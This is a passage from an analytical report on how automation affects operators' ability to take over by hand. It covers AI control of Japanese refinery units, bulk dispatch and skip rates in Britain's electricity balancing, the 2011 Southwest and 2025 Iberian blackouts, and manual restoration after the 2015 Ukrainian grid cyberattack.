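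Plant owners are also giving AI larger tasks. In the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), a plant owner said it would leave only non-critical facilities to AI. Less than three years later, another company in the ENEOS group put an AI in continuous control of a crude oil unit at its Kawasaki refinery. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) describes a system that monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. ENEOS and Preferred Networks developed the system together and plan to extend it to other refineries. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says the aim is to make operation "independent of human skills" because experienced operators are becoming scarce.

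A staff member at Yokkaichi said that a person cannot operate even two valves at the same time. Returning thirteen to manual control would be much harder, especially with a smaller crew. At a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi in 2026, Honeywell demonstrated AI agents that deal with abnormal conditions before they develop. Hydrocarbon Engineering reports that this should increase each operator's "scope of responsibilities". If companies use such systems to give each operator more equipment, an operator who has to take over will have more to run by hand than before the AI was installed.

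## Britain's electricity dispatch: from single instructions to bulk instructions

Engineers in Britain's electricity control room have more equipment to manage, mainly because hundreds of batteries and small generators now share work that a few large power stations used to do. Software prepares instructions for this equipment in batches, and an engineer approves each batch. The engineers still have formal control, but they could not send the same instructions one at a time.

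### How engineers balance supply and demand

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. The grid's frequency falls below its target of 50 hertz when supply is too low and rises above it when supply is too high. Companies trade most electricity in advance, and Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) corrects the remaining imbalance.

It does this mainly through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. The company running each power station or battery tells NESO how it plans to run the unit and names a price for changing that plan. An "offer" is a price for supplying more power, and a "bid" is a price for supplying less. An engineer accepts an offer or bid by sending the unit an instruction that sets how much power to deliver and for how long.

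Engineers look for the cheapest bids and offers, but each part of the network can carry only so much power. If the lines out of Scotland are full, extra Scottish wind power can't reach England, however cheap it is. Engineers monitor 30 to 40 such limits, called constraints, and up to ten may be active at once, according to NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025). On Sunday 19 October 2025, a very windy day, they held back 3 to 4 gigawatts of wind power for most of the day and brought on 2 to 3 gigawatts elsewhere. For long constraints like this, they cover most of the volume with half-hour instructions, staggering the end times so that large blocks don't all finish together. They use shorter instructions to deal with changes.

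In 2023, before the new platform arrived, an algorithm already calculated a target every five minutes for each "zone", a group of units that one engineer handles, according to NESO's *Answers to your questions*. The National Balancing Engineer checked the targets and passed them to colleagues, who instructed the units. In Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries*, Waqquas Bukhsh of the University of Strathclyde says issuing one instruction takes about 40 seconds.

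### The Open Balancing Platform

Bukhsh wrote the optimiser at the core of the Open Balancing Platform, which NESO's predecessor launched on 12 December 2023. Bulk dispatch works like this:

1. An engineer enters a requirement, such as 100 megawatts in 15 minutes.
2. The optimiser ranks the available units by price, allowing for technical limits such as how fast each can change its output.
3. It proposes a set of instructions.
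4. The engineer sends them all with one button, or removes some units and runs the optimiser again.

That is level 5 on the ten-level scale, where the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. National Grid ESO, as the operator was then known, described the change as a move from two or three instructions a minute to 300 instructions several times an hour.

Many more functions followed. The table separates the functions NESO has delivered from those it had only planned. It is based on the 2025 slides, NESO's March *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) and a July update from NESO (2026).

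| Function | Date | Status by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk dispatch of batteries and small units | December 2023 | Delivered |
| Fast dispatch, which proposes battery instructions in under 10 seconds for urgent frequency corrections | March 2024 | Delivered |
| Constraint tools, which show when a limit is about to be breached and let engineers create instructions on the same screen | April to October 2025 | Delivered |
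| Price-stack dispatch, in which an engineer picks many units from a list ranked by price and the platform instructs them together | October 2025 | Delivered, and since extended to all units |
| National optimiser, which gives advice for the whole system every five minutes | December 2025 | Live by March, but still running in parallel with the old one |
| Voltage instructions | Planned for February 2026 | Not confirmed |
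| Non-market units, which sell services to NESO from outside the Balancing Mechanism | October 2025 to April 2026 | Delivered |
| Optimiser for units behind a constraint | Planned for April 2026, then for April to June | Not confirmed |
| Electronic links to power stations and batteries | Planned for March 2026, then for April to June | Not confirmed |

NESO has retired much less than it has added. In April 2026 it closed the separate system that had handled non-market units. It plans to retire the old scheduling system in September 2027 and the last old Balancing Mechanism systems, including SORT, in December 2027. NESO said in 2023 that engineers could still use SORT to instruct any unit by hand.

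Tasks have moved to the new systems faster than the old systems have been retired. In September 2024, National Grid ESO (2024) still listed manual instructions, constraint management and national optimisation under the old systems. By March 2026, NESO listed only scheduling and the electronic links under them. Engineers therefore still have an older system to fall back on, but they use it for less and less. Keeping it indefinitely would also cause problems, because NESO says working with both systems at once can be challenging.

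### Seven clicks instead of 600

In one example from NESO, a job that took 600 clicks in the old systems took seven on the new platform. If each click takes three seconds, the time fell from 30 minutes to 21 seconds. NESO does not say how many instructions this involved, but at Bukhsh's figure of 40 seconds per instruction, an engineer could send 45 in 30 minutes. That number seems about right, since the operator said in 2023 that a typical run produced 25 to 50 instructions.

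One engineer would need half an hour to send 45 instructions, which is too slow for much of this work because the dispatch advice changes every five minutes. Sending them within five minutes would take about six engineers doing nothing else, and NESO lists four balancing engineer posts on its energy team. A batch of 300 would take one engineer 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The average load understates the work, because instructions are needed in bursts and the people sending them also have to decide what to send. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* (Dyke, 2026) reports more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026. If each was a single instruction and they were spread evenly, about three people working without a break, day and night, could have sent them all.

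Instructions have also become smaller. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the energy that engineers dispatched from batteries grew by 425 percent, while the number of battery instructions grew by 1,347 percent, according to NESO's *Skip rates*. The average instruction therefore moved about a third as much energy as before. An optimiser can spread a requirement over many units with almost no extra effort, but anyone repeating the work by hand needs nearly three times as many instructions for the same energy.

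An engineer without the optimiser would probably send a few instructions to large power stations instead of many to small units. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) listed the extra time needed to instruct many small units by hand as a possible reason why engineers pass over cheaper units. Manual dispatch can still balance the grid this way if enough large units are available, but it can't reproduce what the optimiser does.

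### Telephone dispatch and the end of planned outages

If the electronic systems are down, engineers give instructions by telephone. NESO says this adds to their workload and refers to "the impracticality of dispatching large numbers of small units using telephone". Suppose the grid needs 100 megawatts within 15 minutes and each call takes two minutes. One call to a gas power station might be enough, but ten calls to 10-megawatt batteries would take one engineer 20 minutes.

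The operator has known about this problem for years. National Grid ESO's *GC0134*, a proposed rule change written before December 2019, sought to drop the telephone requirement for small units. It argued that calling them was impractical, especially in an emergency, when engineers would have to make many calls for relatively little power.

A telephone fallback also needs someone to answer. NESO's *Guidance Note* (2025) says that the people controlling a unit in the Balancing Mechanism must generally be reachable at all times and act on telephone instructions without delay. Some sites, mostly smaller ones, have to be staffed only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Calls to them at night may therefore go unanswered, however well the control room has practised.

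Engineers used to dispatch by telephone during planned outages of the balancing systems. NESO estimates that each two-hour outage cost £700,000, because engineers could not choose the cheapest units. At that rate, a week of telephone dispatch would cost about £59 million. In November 2025 NESO moved the platform to a new version that runs across several data centres and needs no planned outages. The electronic links were still on the old systems in March 2026, so some planned outages may have continued.

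Ending these planned outages saves money and makes dispatch more reliable, but each one also gave engineers, and the people who answered their calls, some practice at a time NESO had chosen. They will presumably now lose that practice and, with it, some of their skill. NESO does not seem to have published how often the outages happened, how well people coped or whether drills will replace them, though it may run drills it doesn't report.

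Unplanned faults probably still give engineers some practice. In 2026, NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* found that failures of the electronic links measurably affected which units engineers skipped. But losing contact with a few units is much easier to handle than losing the platform.

The control room also has a backup called the Contingency Logging System. After feedback from engineers, NESO decided to make it work with the old and new systems at the same time, in case the platform failed. NESO first planned this upgrade for January to April 2026, then moved it to April to June to match the transfer of the electronic links. The July update lists the backup among the control room's systems but does not say whether the upgrade is finished.

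NESO has not published how many instructions the backup can handle in an hour. A backup that handled 50 an hour might be enough to run the large power stations, but it could not replace bulk dispatch.

### Skip rates and the pressure to follow the software

Battery owners have long complained that engineers pass over their units and use more expensive gas power stations. Bukhsh told Utility Week that the optimiser was an answer to these complaints: "We have taken out that human element."

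NESO measures the problem with a skip rate. A skip happens when engineers accept a more expensive action although a cheaper one was available. For each five-minute period,

skip rate = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

where *S* is the cheaper energy that engineers passed over and *T* is the energy they took from among the cheapest options. In NESO's example, engineers need 5 megawatt-hours and have 11 blocks of 1 megawatt-hour, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. They take blocks 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The cheapest five were blocks 1 to 5, so they skipped blocks 3 and 4, and the skip rate is 2/5, or 40 percent. NESO first removes options that engineers could not have used, such as power stations that need more than half an hour's notice.

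Dyke reports that the rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent in December. Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026) gives an average of 39 percent for the year. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the improvement continued in 2026. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the rate fell from 49 to 38 percent for batteries and from 59 to 49 percent for pumped-storage hydropower. The rate across all technologies was 9 percent lower.

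Publishing a figure like this puts pressure on engineers to accept the software's choices. NESO has given them a live display of skips, trains them to avoid skips and has discussed setting a target. It also has a research project meant to encourage "convergence" between engineers and their support tools. These measures could make dispatch cheaper, but they may also make engineers more hesitant to depart from a recommendation that looks wrong.

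Some skips are good decisions. Suppose a battery behind a full power line plans to export. An engineer can pay it to hold back, but it may try to sell the same energy in the next period, and NESO then has to pay again. The engineer may therefore pass over the battery and choose an action that costs more now but less over the whole day. NESO still records this as a skip. In October and November 2026 it consulted on how to handle such batteries, and its shortlist included calling on generators before storage, which would replace some of the engineers' judgement with a rule.

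The skip rate is also a poor measure of how closely engineers follow the software, because an engineer could accept every recommendation and still produce skips. NESO's 2026 analysis found that splitting the work into zones had a strong effect on skips, since engineers may accept an expensive unit in one zone while a cheaper one goes unused in another. Features of the new platform and the older system's dispatch advice each had a moderate effect.

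Individual engineers' discretion had only a weak effect on the skip rate. NESO generally called an effect weak if it changed the skip rate by less than 0.5 percent or accounted for less than 1 percent of the energy involved, but used some judgement where its measures disagreed. The effect was moderate for engineers with fewer shifts in the data, though NESO warned that this part of the analysis had clear limitations.

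This makes it less likely that individual engineers' preferences explain the high skip rates, and suggests that putting more pressure on them would achieve little. But engineers may make similar choices because they all use the same tools, and the analysis did not test how well they would choose without them, so a weak effect does not show that they could manage without the software.

### What engineers still control

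Engineers decide how much power they need, check the proposed instructions and can remove any unit. They can also create individual instructions in the platform, including emergency ones. In price-stack dispatch, they also choose the units, and the software only prepares and sends the instructions. This removes most of the clicking but still gives engineers practice in making choices, which Google's operators lost when direct control replaced recommendations.

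NESO has also enlarged its balancing team, although automation often comes with a smaller crew. It added a control room post for an engineer who handles batteries, and the post has been staffed around the clock since 2025.

The platform's first weeks showed how an approval step can fail. In June 2023 the operator said that the first release would have no price limit above which it would never use a unit, but that engineers would see the cost of proposed instructions and could remove them. Soon after the launch, the platform accepted some extremely high offers from batteries. Paul Mason of the battery developer Harmony Energy told Utility Week that owners had probably set prices of £10,000 per megawatt-hour because they did not want to be called on.

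The operator traced the fault to how the optimiser handled fast changes in output near the boundary between two half-hour trading periods. Engineers had the final say on every batch, yet these instructions went out. It is unclear from the accounts whether the engineers missed the true cost on the screen or were never shown it, in which case their approval could not have caught the problem.

The operator then successfully overrode the platform, dispatching batteries without it until fixing the fault on 8 January 2024. According to Mason, the platform had been live for only a couple of days before the pause, so engineers must have used older tools for most of December. They still dispatched an average of 990 megawatt-hours a day from batteries that month, almost 90 percent of January's average of 1,110, according to Modo Energy figures in Utility Week.

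That is the best evidence that the control room could work without the platform, but it is three years old. Engineers had used the older tools every day until the week of the launch. One of these tools, Vergil, was software that the operator had recently developed to dispatch batteries more efficiently, so the control room went back to simpler automation more than to manual work. Since the launch, the energy dispatched from batteries has grown by more than 1,000 percent, according to Dyke. NESO planned to retire Vergil by October 2025, but its July 2026 slides still list it.

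| Condition | Choosing units by hand in the platform | Dispatching by telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Engineers may do it, but managers asked them in 2023 to use bulk dispatch first for batteries and small units. | Grid rules provide for telephone instructions. |
| Control path | Good while the platform works. The old systems offer a second route until they close. | Needs working telephones and someone to answer at each site. |
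| Awareness | New screens bring more of the information together. | Depends on which displays still work. |
| Time | Enough for a few units, too little for hundreds. | Enough for a few large power stations. |
| Skill | Engineers can practise in normal work. | Unknown now that planned outages are ending. |
| Bearable cost | More expensive choices and more skips. | About £350,000 an hour, on NESO's estimate. |

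Changes in the grid could make the telephone more or less useful. Britain had 7.5 gigawatts of grid-scale batteries at the end of 2025, and the government wants 23 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. If many small batteries replace large gas power stations, engineers will have to make more calls for the same power. But someone at NESO's November 2025 event argued that future batteries will be large and connected directly to the transmission network. Engineers could instruct a few large batteries by telephone about as easily as a few power stations.

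### Volta and the limits of approval

NESO is also developing AI for the control room in a programme called Volta. In *Volta programme*, Ahmadi describes machine-learning models that would forecast a range of possible conditions, and optimisers that would plan generation, reserves and network flows together. Engineers could then compare scenarios and their risks. The programme started from a vision drawn up by Google's Tapestry. Its goals include "enhanced or automated operator decision support", a phrase that doesn't specify how much a person would still decide.

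Volta does not run the grid. Its roadmap, which extends to the end of 2027, includes a period of "shadowing" in the control room before full use. In November 2025 NESO called Volta's "Grand Optimiser" an innovation project that would first produce a design, and in July 2026 it still described the programme as longer-term work. Some parts are due sooner. In March 2026 NESO planned to add Volta's demand forecasts to the platform's demand predictor by October 2026. An optimiser that draws on Volta's work is due in June 2027 and would help decide in advance which units should be running. Separately, machine-learning models already recommend how much spare capacity to hold, a function that NESO reported as live in March 2026.

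NESO has a strong argument for going further. Summarising an independent review of the control room, it said the job's complexity "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". If so, engineers cannot realistically be expected to do the whole job by hand, and a good fallback would need simpler software that they can understand and use under pressure. The old systems now partly serve as this fallback, but NESO plans to close them by the end of 2027.

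Bulk dispatch is still decision support, because a person approves each batch, with small exceptions. In March 2025 NESO said that its wind tool could automatically resend an instruction with the same target once an engineer had sent the first one. Automatic protection, which acts faster than people can, also works without approval.

But engineers check much less when they approve a batch than when they approve each instruction. Spending five seconds on each of 300 instructions would take 25 minutes, longer than the 15 minutes in Bukhsh's example. An engineer approves all 300 but has time to check only the total, the cost and a few units that look odd. Bukhsh described the job as a "sense check" followed by the press of a button.

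## Grid events too fast for operators: the 2011 Southwest blackout and the 2025 Iberian blackout

An engineer in Britain's control room usually has minutes to review a batch of instructions. When a major line fails, the grid may need a response within seconds, so engineers have long let automatic rules act without anyone's approval. In the American Southwest in 2011, two such rules helped black out San Diego while operators thought they had half an hour to act. In Spain in 2025, operators still did part of the voltage control by hand and could not keep up.

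### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme is an automatic rule that disconnects generators, customers or lines when a preset condition occurs. Unlike an ordinary protective relay, which disconnects faulty or overloaded equipment, it can disconnect healthy equipment elsewhere to protect the rest of the grid.

Grid companies add these schemes because they are usually much cheaper and quicker than building lines. American operators must run the grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any one line, generator or transformer. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts. The operator can send only 1,000 megawatts over the pair, because all of it would move to one line if the other failed. With a scheme that disconnects 600 megawatts of generation as soon as either line fails, the operator can send 1,600 megawatts, as long as the receiving area can cope with suddenly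 losing 600 megawatts.

Each scheme solves a local problem, such as a new power station behind a weak transformer, so the schemes accumulate one at a time. The inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which writes North American grid reliability standards, mentions at least four in and around southern California (FERC and NERC, 2012). Engineers can design each one sensibly and still not know what happens when several operate within a minute of each other.

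### The cascade of 8 September 2011

On a hot afternoon, power was reaching the San Diego area by three routes: a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona, five 230-kilovolt lines from the north, and smaller local networks in between. A technician was isolating equipment at an Arizona substation. While arranging help for a later step, he wrote a time on the wrong line of his checklist and so skipped two steps. The next switch he opened was still carrying current. The current arced, and automatic protection disconnected the Arizona line in 43 milliseconds.

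The grid should have survived this, as it had when the same line failed in July. Most of the power shifted to the northern lines, but about 23 percent went through the small networks, including one run by a local utility, the Imperial Irrigation District. The load on two of its transformers in the Coachella Valley rose to 130 percent of their normal rating. Imperial had set their overload relays to trip at 127 percent, and the relays disconnected both transformers within 40 seconds.

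Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining paths. The five northern lines reached San Diego through the San Onofre nuclear plant, where a separation scheme would disconnect them all if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps.

| Time | Event | Current on the northern lines afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Arizona line disconnects. | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | The two Coachella Valley transformers disconnect. | 6,600 |
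| 15:32:10 | Imperial's Ramon transformer disconnects, and many of its customers lose power. | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant disconnect. | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | Another line in Imperial's network disconnects. | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | A remedial action scheme on the "S Line", which joins Imperial to San Diego's network, disconnects generators in Mexico. | 9,500 |
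| 15:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects the S Line. | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts the northern lines. | None |

That left San Diego, part of Arizona and the north of Baja California cut off from the rest of the grid, with far more demand than generation. Automatic load shedding began cutting off customers in less than a second. But in the Mexican part, generators producing about 590 megawatts disconnected, which more than cancelled the 512 megawatts of demand that load shedding had removed. Seventeen seconds after the separation, the whole area had lost power. The blackout affected about 2.7 million customers.

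### What operators could see, and how long they could act

Forty-four minutes before the Arizona line failed, Imperial's software had calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other enough to disconnect it. The operator didn't have the page showing this result open, and the software had no audible alarm. FERC and NERC doubted that seeing the result would have changed much, because Imperial habitually waited for the first failure before responding.

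Its written plan for losing both transformers was to start gas turbines and ask California's grid operator to change the output of other generators. The quickest turbines took about ten minutes to reach full output, but the next transformer failed after four, so the override was only nominal. The operator later told the inquiry that he would have had "very little time", if any.

Operators elsewhere misjudged how much time they had. The Arizona utility told others that its line would be back within minutes. But the voltages at the line's two ends were too far out of step to reconnect it, and the utility had no tool that could show this while the line was out. Reconnecting it would have required shifting about 1,800 megawatts of generation. California's grid operator saw that flow on the northern lines was above its normal limit and believed it had 30 minutes to reduce it, so it called on generators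 that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start.

Nobody was monitoring the 8,000-amp trigger. The regional coordinator, which had authority over all these companies, had two operators on shift in each of its two offices. Alarms came in faster than they could sort them, and one operator, assigned to study possible failures, left that desk to help answer the telephone. The coordinator issued no instructions during the event.

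San Diego's utility estimated that it could have cut off about 240 megawatts of customers in two to two and a half minutes. To finish before the northern lines disconnected, it would have had to start by about 15:36, when the current was still several hundred amps below the 8,000-amp trigger. Even that might not have been enough. The trigger corresponded to about 3,100 megawatts, so cutting 240 megawatts would have lowered the current by roughly 620 amps, from its final 8,700 to about 8,080, still above the trigger. Operators would have needed to start earlier and cut off more customers, and nobody had told them they needed to. FERC and NERC concluded that no operator could have acted quickly enough once the current had passed the trigger at 15:37:55.

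### Failures of the schemes and failures of planning

The S Line scheme worked as Imperial had configured it. Its main purpose was to protect a transformer at the El Centro substation, but that transformer was carrying only 38 percent of its normal rating when the scheme operated. The transformer's own overload relay would not have acted below 178 percent. FERC and NERC questioned whether the scheme was still needed, because Imperial had added another transformer at El Centro since introducing it, and other changes had addressed its second purpose.

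The S Line scheme disconnected generators that were helping to supply San Diego, so the city drew more power through the northern lines. In the inquiry's simulation, if the scheme had disconnected only the S Line and left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps and San Diego would probably have kept its power. But if the scheme had been switched off, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amps, the San Onofre scheme would still have acted, and the city would still have lost power.

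The San Onofre scheme had never operated before. Its owner, Southern California Edison, classed it as a "Safety Net" for extreme events and believed it did not have to study the effects. Edison had not checked what would happen to the nuclear plant next door, and both reactors shut down. According to the simulation, San Diego would have kept its power if the scheme had not operated. Even on an ordinary day, the scheme could have caused a blackout by itself if it had operated by mistake when San Diego's demand was above 3,500 megawatts, as it was for 851 hours in 2010.

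FERC and NERC, however, put most of the blame on planning and monitoring. Generating 600 megawatts more near the S Line and 600 less in Arizona would have left the Coachella Valley transformers at about 111 percent after the first failure, well below the level at which they would disconnect. Imperial's day-ahead study did not model how losing the Arizona line would affect these transformers, and its neighbours mostly ignored them because one side ran at a voltage too low to count as part of the main grid. Poor planning started the cascade, and the automatic schemes spread it to San Diego. Imperial's network would have collapsed even without the San Onofre scheme.

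### Periodic review under PRC-012-2

Both schemes had gone without regular review because the western grid's regional body left safety nets and local schemes out of its definition of a remedial action scheme until October 2011. FERC and NERC recommended periodic reviews of all of them to check that each was still necessary, worked with the others and had no unintended effects.

NERC's later standard on these schemes, PRC-012-2, took effect in 2021 and makes much of this compulsory. The area's reliability coordinator must review a new or modified scheme before the owner puts it into service. Planners must then evaluate every scheme at least once every five calendar years to determine whether it still deals with the problem it was designed for, whether it interacts badly with other schemes or protection systems, and what would happen if it operated by mistake. Owners must also analyse each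 operation, normally within 120 days, and test most schemes at least every six years.

This is one of the few rules aimed at automation that has built up over time. Companies normally examine software or a relay scheme when they install or change it, but the S Line scheme became a problem largely because the grid around it had changed. An evaluation of it together with the San Onofre scheme would have had a fair chance of finding the interaction. Five years is still a long interval on a quickly changing grid. The evaluation is also narrower than the inquiry wanted, since it does not explicitly cover whether the scheme is still necessary. It also does not test what operators could do if the scheme failed.

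### Spain's manual voltage control

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with a voltage problem. Operators control voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long high-voltage lines supply more reactive power than they absorb when they carry little power, so voltage tends to rise.

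Spain had three main ways to absorb the excess, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators on its 49-member inquiry:

- **Shunt reactors**, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators connected and disconnected them by hand.
- **Conventional power stations**, which could respond automatically. Some did not absorb as much as the rules required, and the rules did not specify how they should respond to fast changes.
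- **Wind and solar plants**, most of which ran at a fixed power factor. They absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing.

The last arrangement can make a voltage rise worse. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, write the relation for a plant that absorbs reactive power as

*Q* = *P* × tan(arccos *pf*)

where *Q* is the reactive power absorbed, *P* the plant's output and *pf* its power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, *Q* is about a fifth of *P*. When large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the blackout, they also stopped absorbing roughly 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power), just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

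In the half hour before that, power and frequency oscillated twice, between 12:03 and 12:22, and operators followed a procedure agreed with France. They reconnected ten lines according to Bialek (2026), or eleven according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). They also reduced exports, and they disconnected some reactors because voltage was low during the oscillations. These manual actions damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which ENTSO-E reports was still within the permitted range.

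By 12:32 about 58 percent of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected. Then the automatic disconnections began:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada. |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect. |

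The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars, so losing them raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose relays then disconnected those plants too. The next large loss came 19 seconds later. Operators could not connect the remaining reactors in time, because each connection took time to decide on and process. ENTSO-E's briefing does not give this time in seconds, but the full report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, found manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds.

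Operators also had little warning. Just before the Granada trip, the main grid voltage there was 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's limit of 435. But many relays measured voltage inside the plants or on the far side of a transformer, where it could be higher. Operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine.

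| Condition | Southwest, 2011 | Spain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Operators could cut off customers, and the regional coordinator could order it. | Operators could switch reactors and lines. |
| Control path | Worked, but San Diego could cut only about 240 megawatts in two and a half minutes. | Reactors were available. Most renewable plants did not adjust to voltage. |
| Awareness | Nobody was monitoring the trigger at San Onofre. | The main grid's voltage looked acceptable at the first large trip. |
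| Time | Minutes at first, then 26 seconds after the current passed the trigger. | 19 seconds between the first two large trips. |
| Skill | Operators had no training on the trigger. | Good enough to stop the oscillations. Hardly relevant in the last half-minute. |
| Bearable cost | Deliberately blacking out some customers. | Low for a reactor, though it could leave the voltage too low if the oscillations returned. |

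### The case for more automation

In Spain the lack of automation was part of the problem. No amount of practice would have let a person diagnose the voltage rise, choose the right reactors and switch them in 19 seconds. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle this kind of failure. The inquiry found that the rise in the last seconds could have been limited only by automatic voltage control from generators, the high-voltage direct-current link with France or STATCOMs, devices that adjust reactive power within hundreds of milliseconds. The final report recommends activating reactive power equipment automatically, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

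Much of the hardware for voltage control was already in place. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, notes that Spain had for years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. Solar industry groups told pv Europe that the rules had not allowed their plants to take part. Spain changed the rules in June 2025. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the grid operator had enabled 15 gigawatts of renewables to control voltage, about 46 percent of the capacity able to do so.

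Albustami and Taha propose going further, with software that estimates how each possible failure would change the voltage at every relay, predicts which plants would disconnect next, and picks the cheapest fast response. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the software flagged every event that led to a second disconnection. But it needs good data on relay settings, and some plants that disconnected in Spain had settings that did not match the requirements.

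Spain's large power companies emphasise what people could have done earlier. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that their association blames the grid operator for running that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large spinning machines that can help hold voltage) and for not acting on earlier warnings. The companies have an interest in saying so, since the inquiry also criticised conventional power stations. But a grid can use both better scheduling and automatic control, and operators can do the scheduling the day before.

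Automation also has to suit the type of failure. Spain's automatic load shedding worked as designed when the frequency fell, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise voltage further. Any new voltage controls will interact with load shedding and with thousands of plant relays, so they will need the repeated review that the San Onofre scheme never had.

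Automatic protection can act less quickly when a problem develops slowly. An overloaded transformer takes time to overheat, so FERC and NERC recommended setting overload relays to at least 150 percent of the normal rating, to leave operators time to act. Imperial had meant to set the relay on its Ramon transformer to 120 percent but had accidentally set it to 207, which kept the transformer running for about four extra minutes. After the blackout, the utility corrected the setting to 120 percent, and the inquiry warned that this had made another cascade more likely.

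## Plants and grids that returned to manual operation: Ukraine in 2015 and Norsk Hydro in 2019

No operator could have stopped the Southwest and Iberian blackouts by hand in the last seconds before the power failed. Restoring power takes hours, and people can do much of that work manually if they still have the controls and the skill. Two cyberattacks tested this by cutting the victims off from their software at a time they had not chosen, so the attacks are better evidence than a company's statement that its staff can switch to manual operation.

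### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers.

They did it by opening circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines, at more than 50 substations. Operators tried to use their workstations but could not log back in, because the attackers had changed the passwords, according to Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*. The override in the control room had failed. The one at the substations still worked, and the companies used it in roughly this order:

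1. Staff disconnected the infected workstations and servers from the grid, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported.
2. Crews drove to the substations.
3. They switched the equipment there from automatic to manual, which presumably also blocked further remote commands.
4. They closed the breakers by hand.

One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 15:30, which cut power to 80,000 customers. It had restored all service by 18:56, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by SANS, a security training organisation. Across all three companies, restoration took three to six hours.

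E&E News reports that the crews could do this because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Closing a breaker is also a much simpler job than running the distillation column at Yokkaichi. A crew has to know which breakers to close and in what order, but a breaker is either open or closed, so nobody has to come back and adjust it every 15 minutes.

The crews also knew the sites. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, credit the quick recovery largely to operators who "still knew how to run things manually". The operators had kept up this skill in their ordinary work by dealing with partial network failures caused by lightning strikes and broken equipment. Bainbridge had made a similar point about control rooms where alarms go off all day.

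The network could run for a time without SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the central software that lets dispatchers watch substations and switch breakers from a distance. If SCADA stops, electricity keeps flowing through the closed breakers. The SANS analyst had seen many utilities lose SCADA for a while without an outage. Once the Ukrainian crews had closed the breakers, they could leave them closed until something else went wrong. In Britain's control room, by contrast, engineers dispatching by telephone must keep issuing new instructions.

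The companies were lucky in some ways. Kyiv averages about −2°C in December, but temperatures that day rose above 10°C in much of the country, so a few hours without power put fewer lives at risk. Sobczak and Behr add that many customers were used to outages and that hospitals kept generators. The outage was also small, and *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), rates its effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

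### Months without automation

The six-hour figure measures how fast crews reconnected customers. Restoring normal operations took far longer, because the attackers had wiped computers and ruined devices that carried commands to the substations. Sobczak and Behr report that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode, and Lee and Conway say the utilities lost automation for almost a year.

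None of these accounts gives the number of extra staff or compares the network's reliability in those months with the year before. A utility in the same position that kept one person at each of 50 substations day and night would need about 250 people, assuming five per post to cover shifts and leave. Sending crews only when something breaks would take far fewer people, but each fault would last at least as long as the crew's drive to the site.

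SANS warned that utilities "more reliant on automation" might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a bill prompted by the attack, similarly states that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. Both are expert judgements, and neither cites a test in which an American utility tried to restore power manually. They are plausible, but the contrast is easy to overstate, because the Ukrainian companies had enough automation for someone to open dozens of breakers remotely. These companies had added remote control while keeping the old manual handles and people who used them.

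### Norsk Hydro's output during the attack

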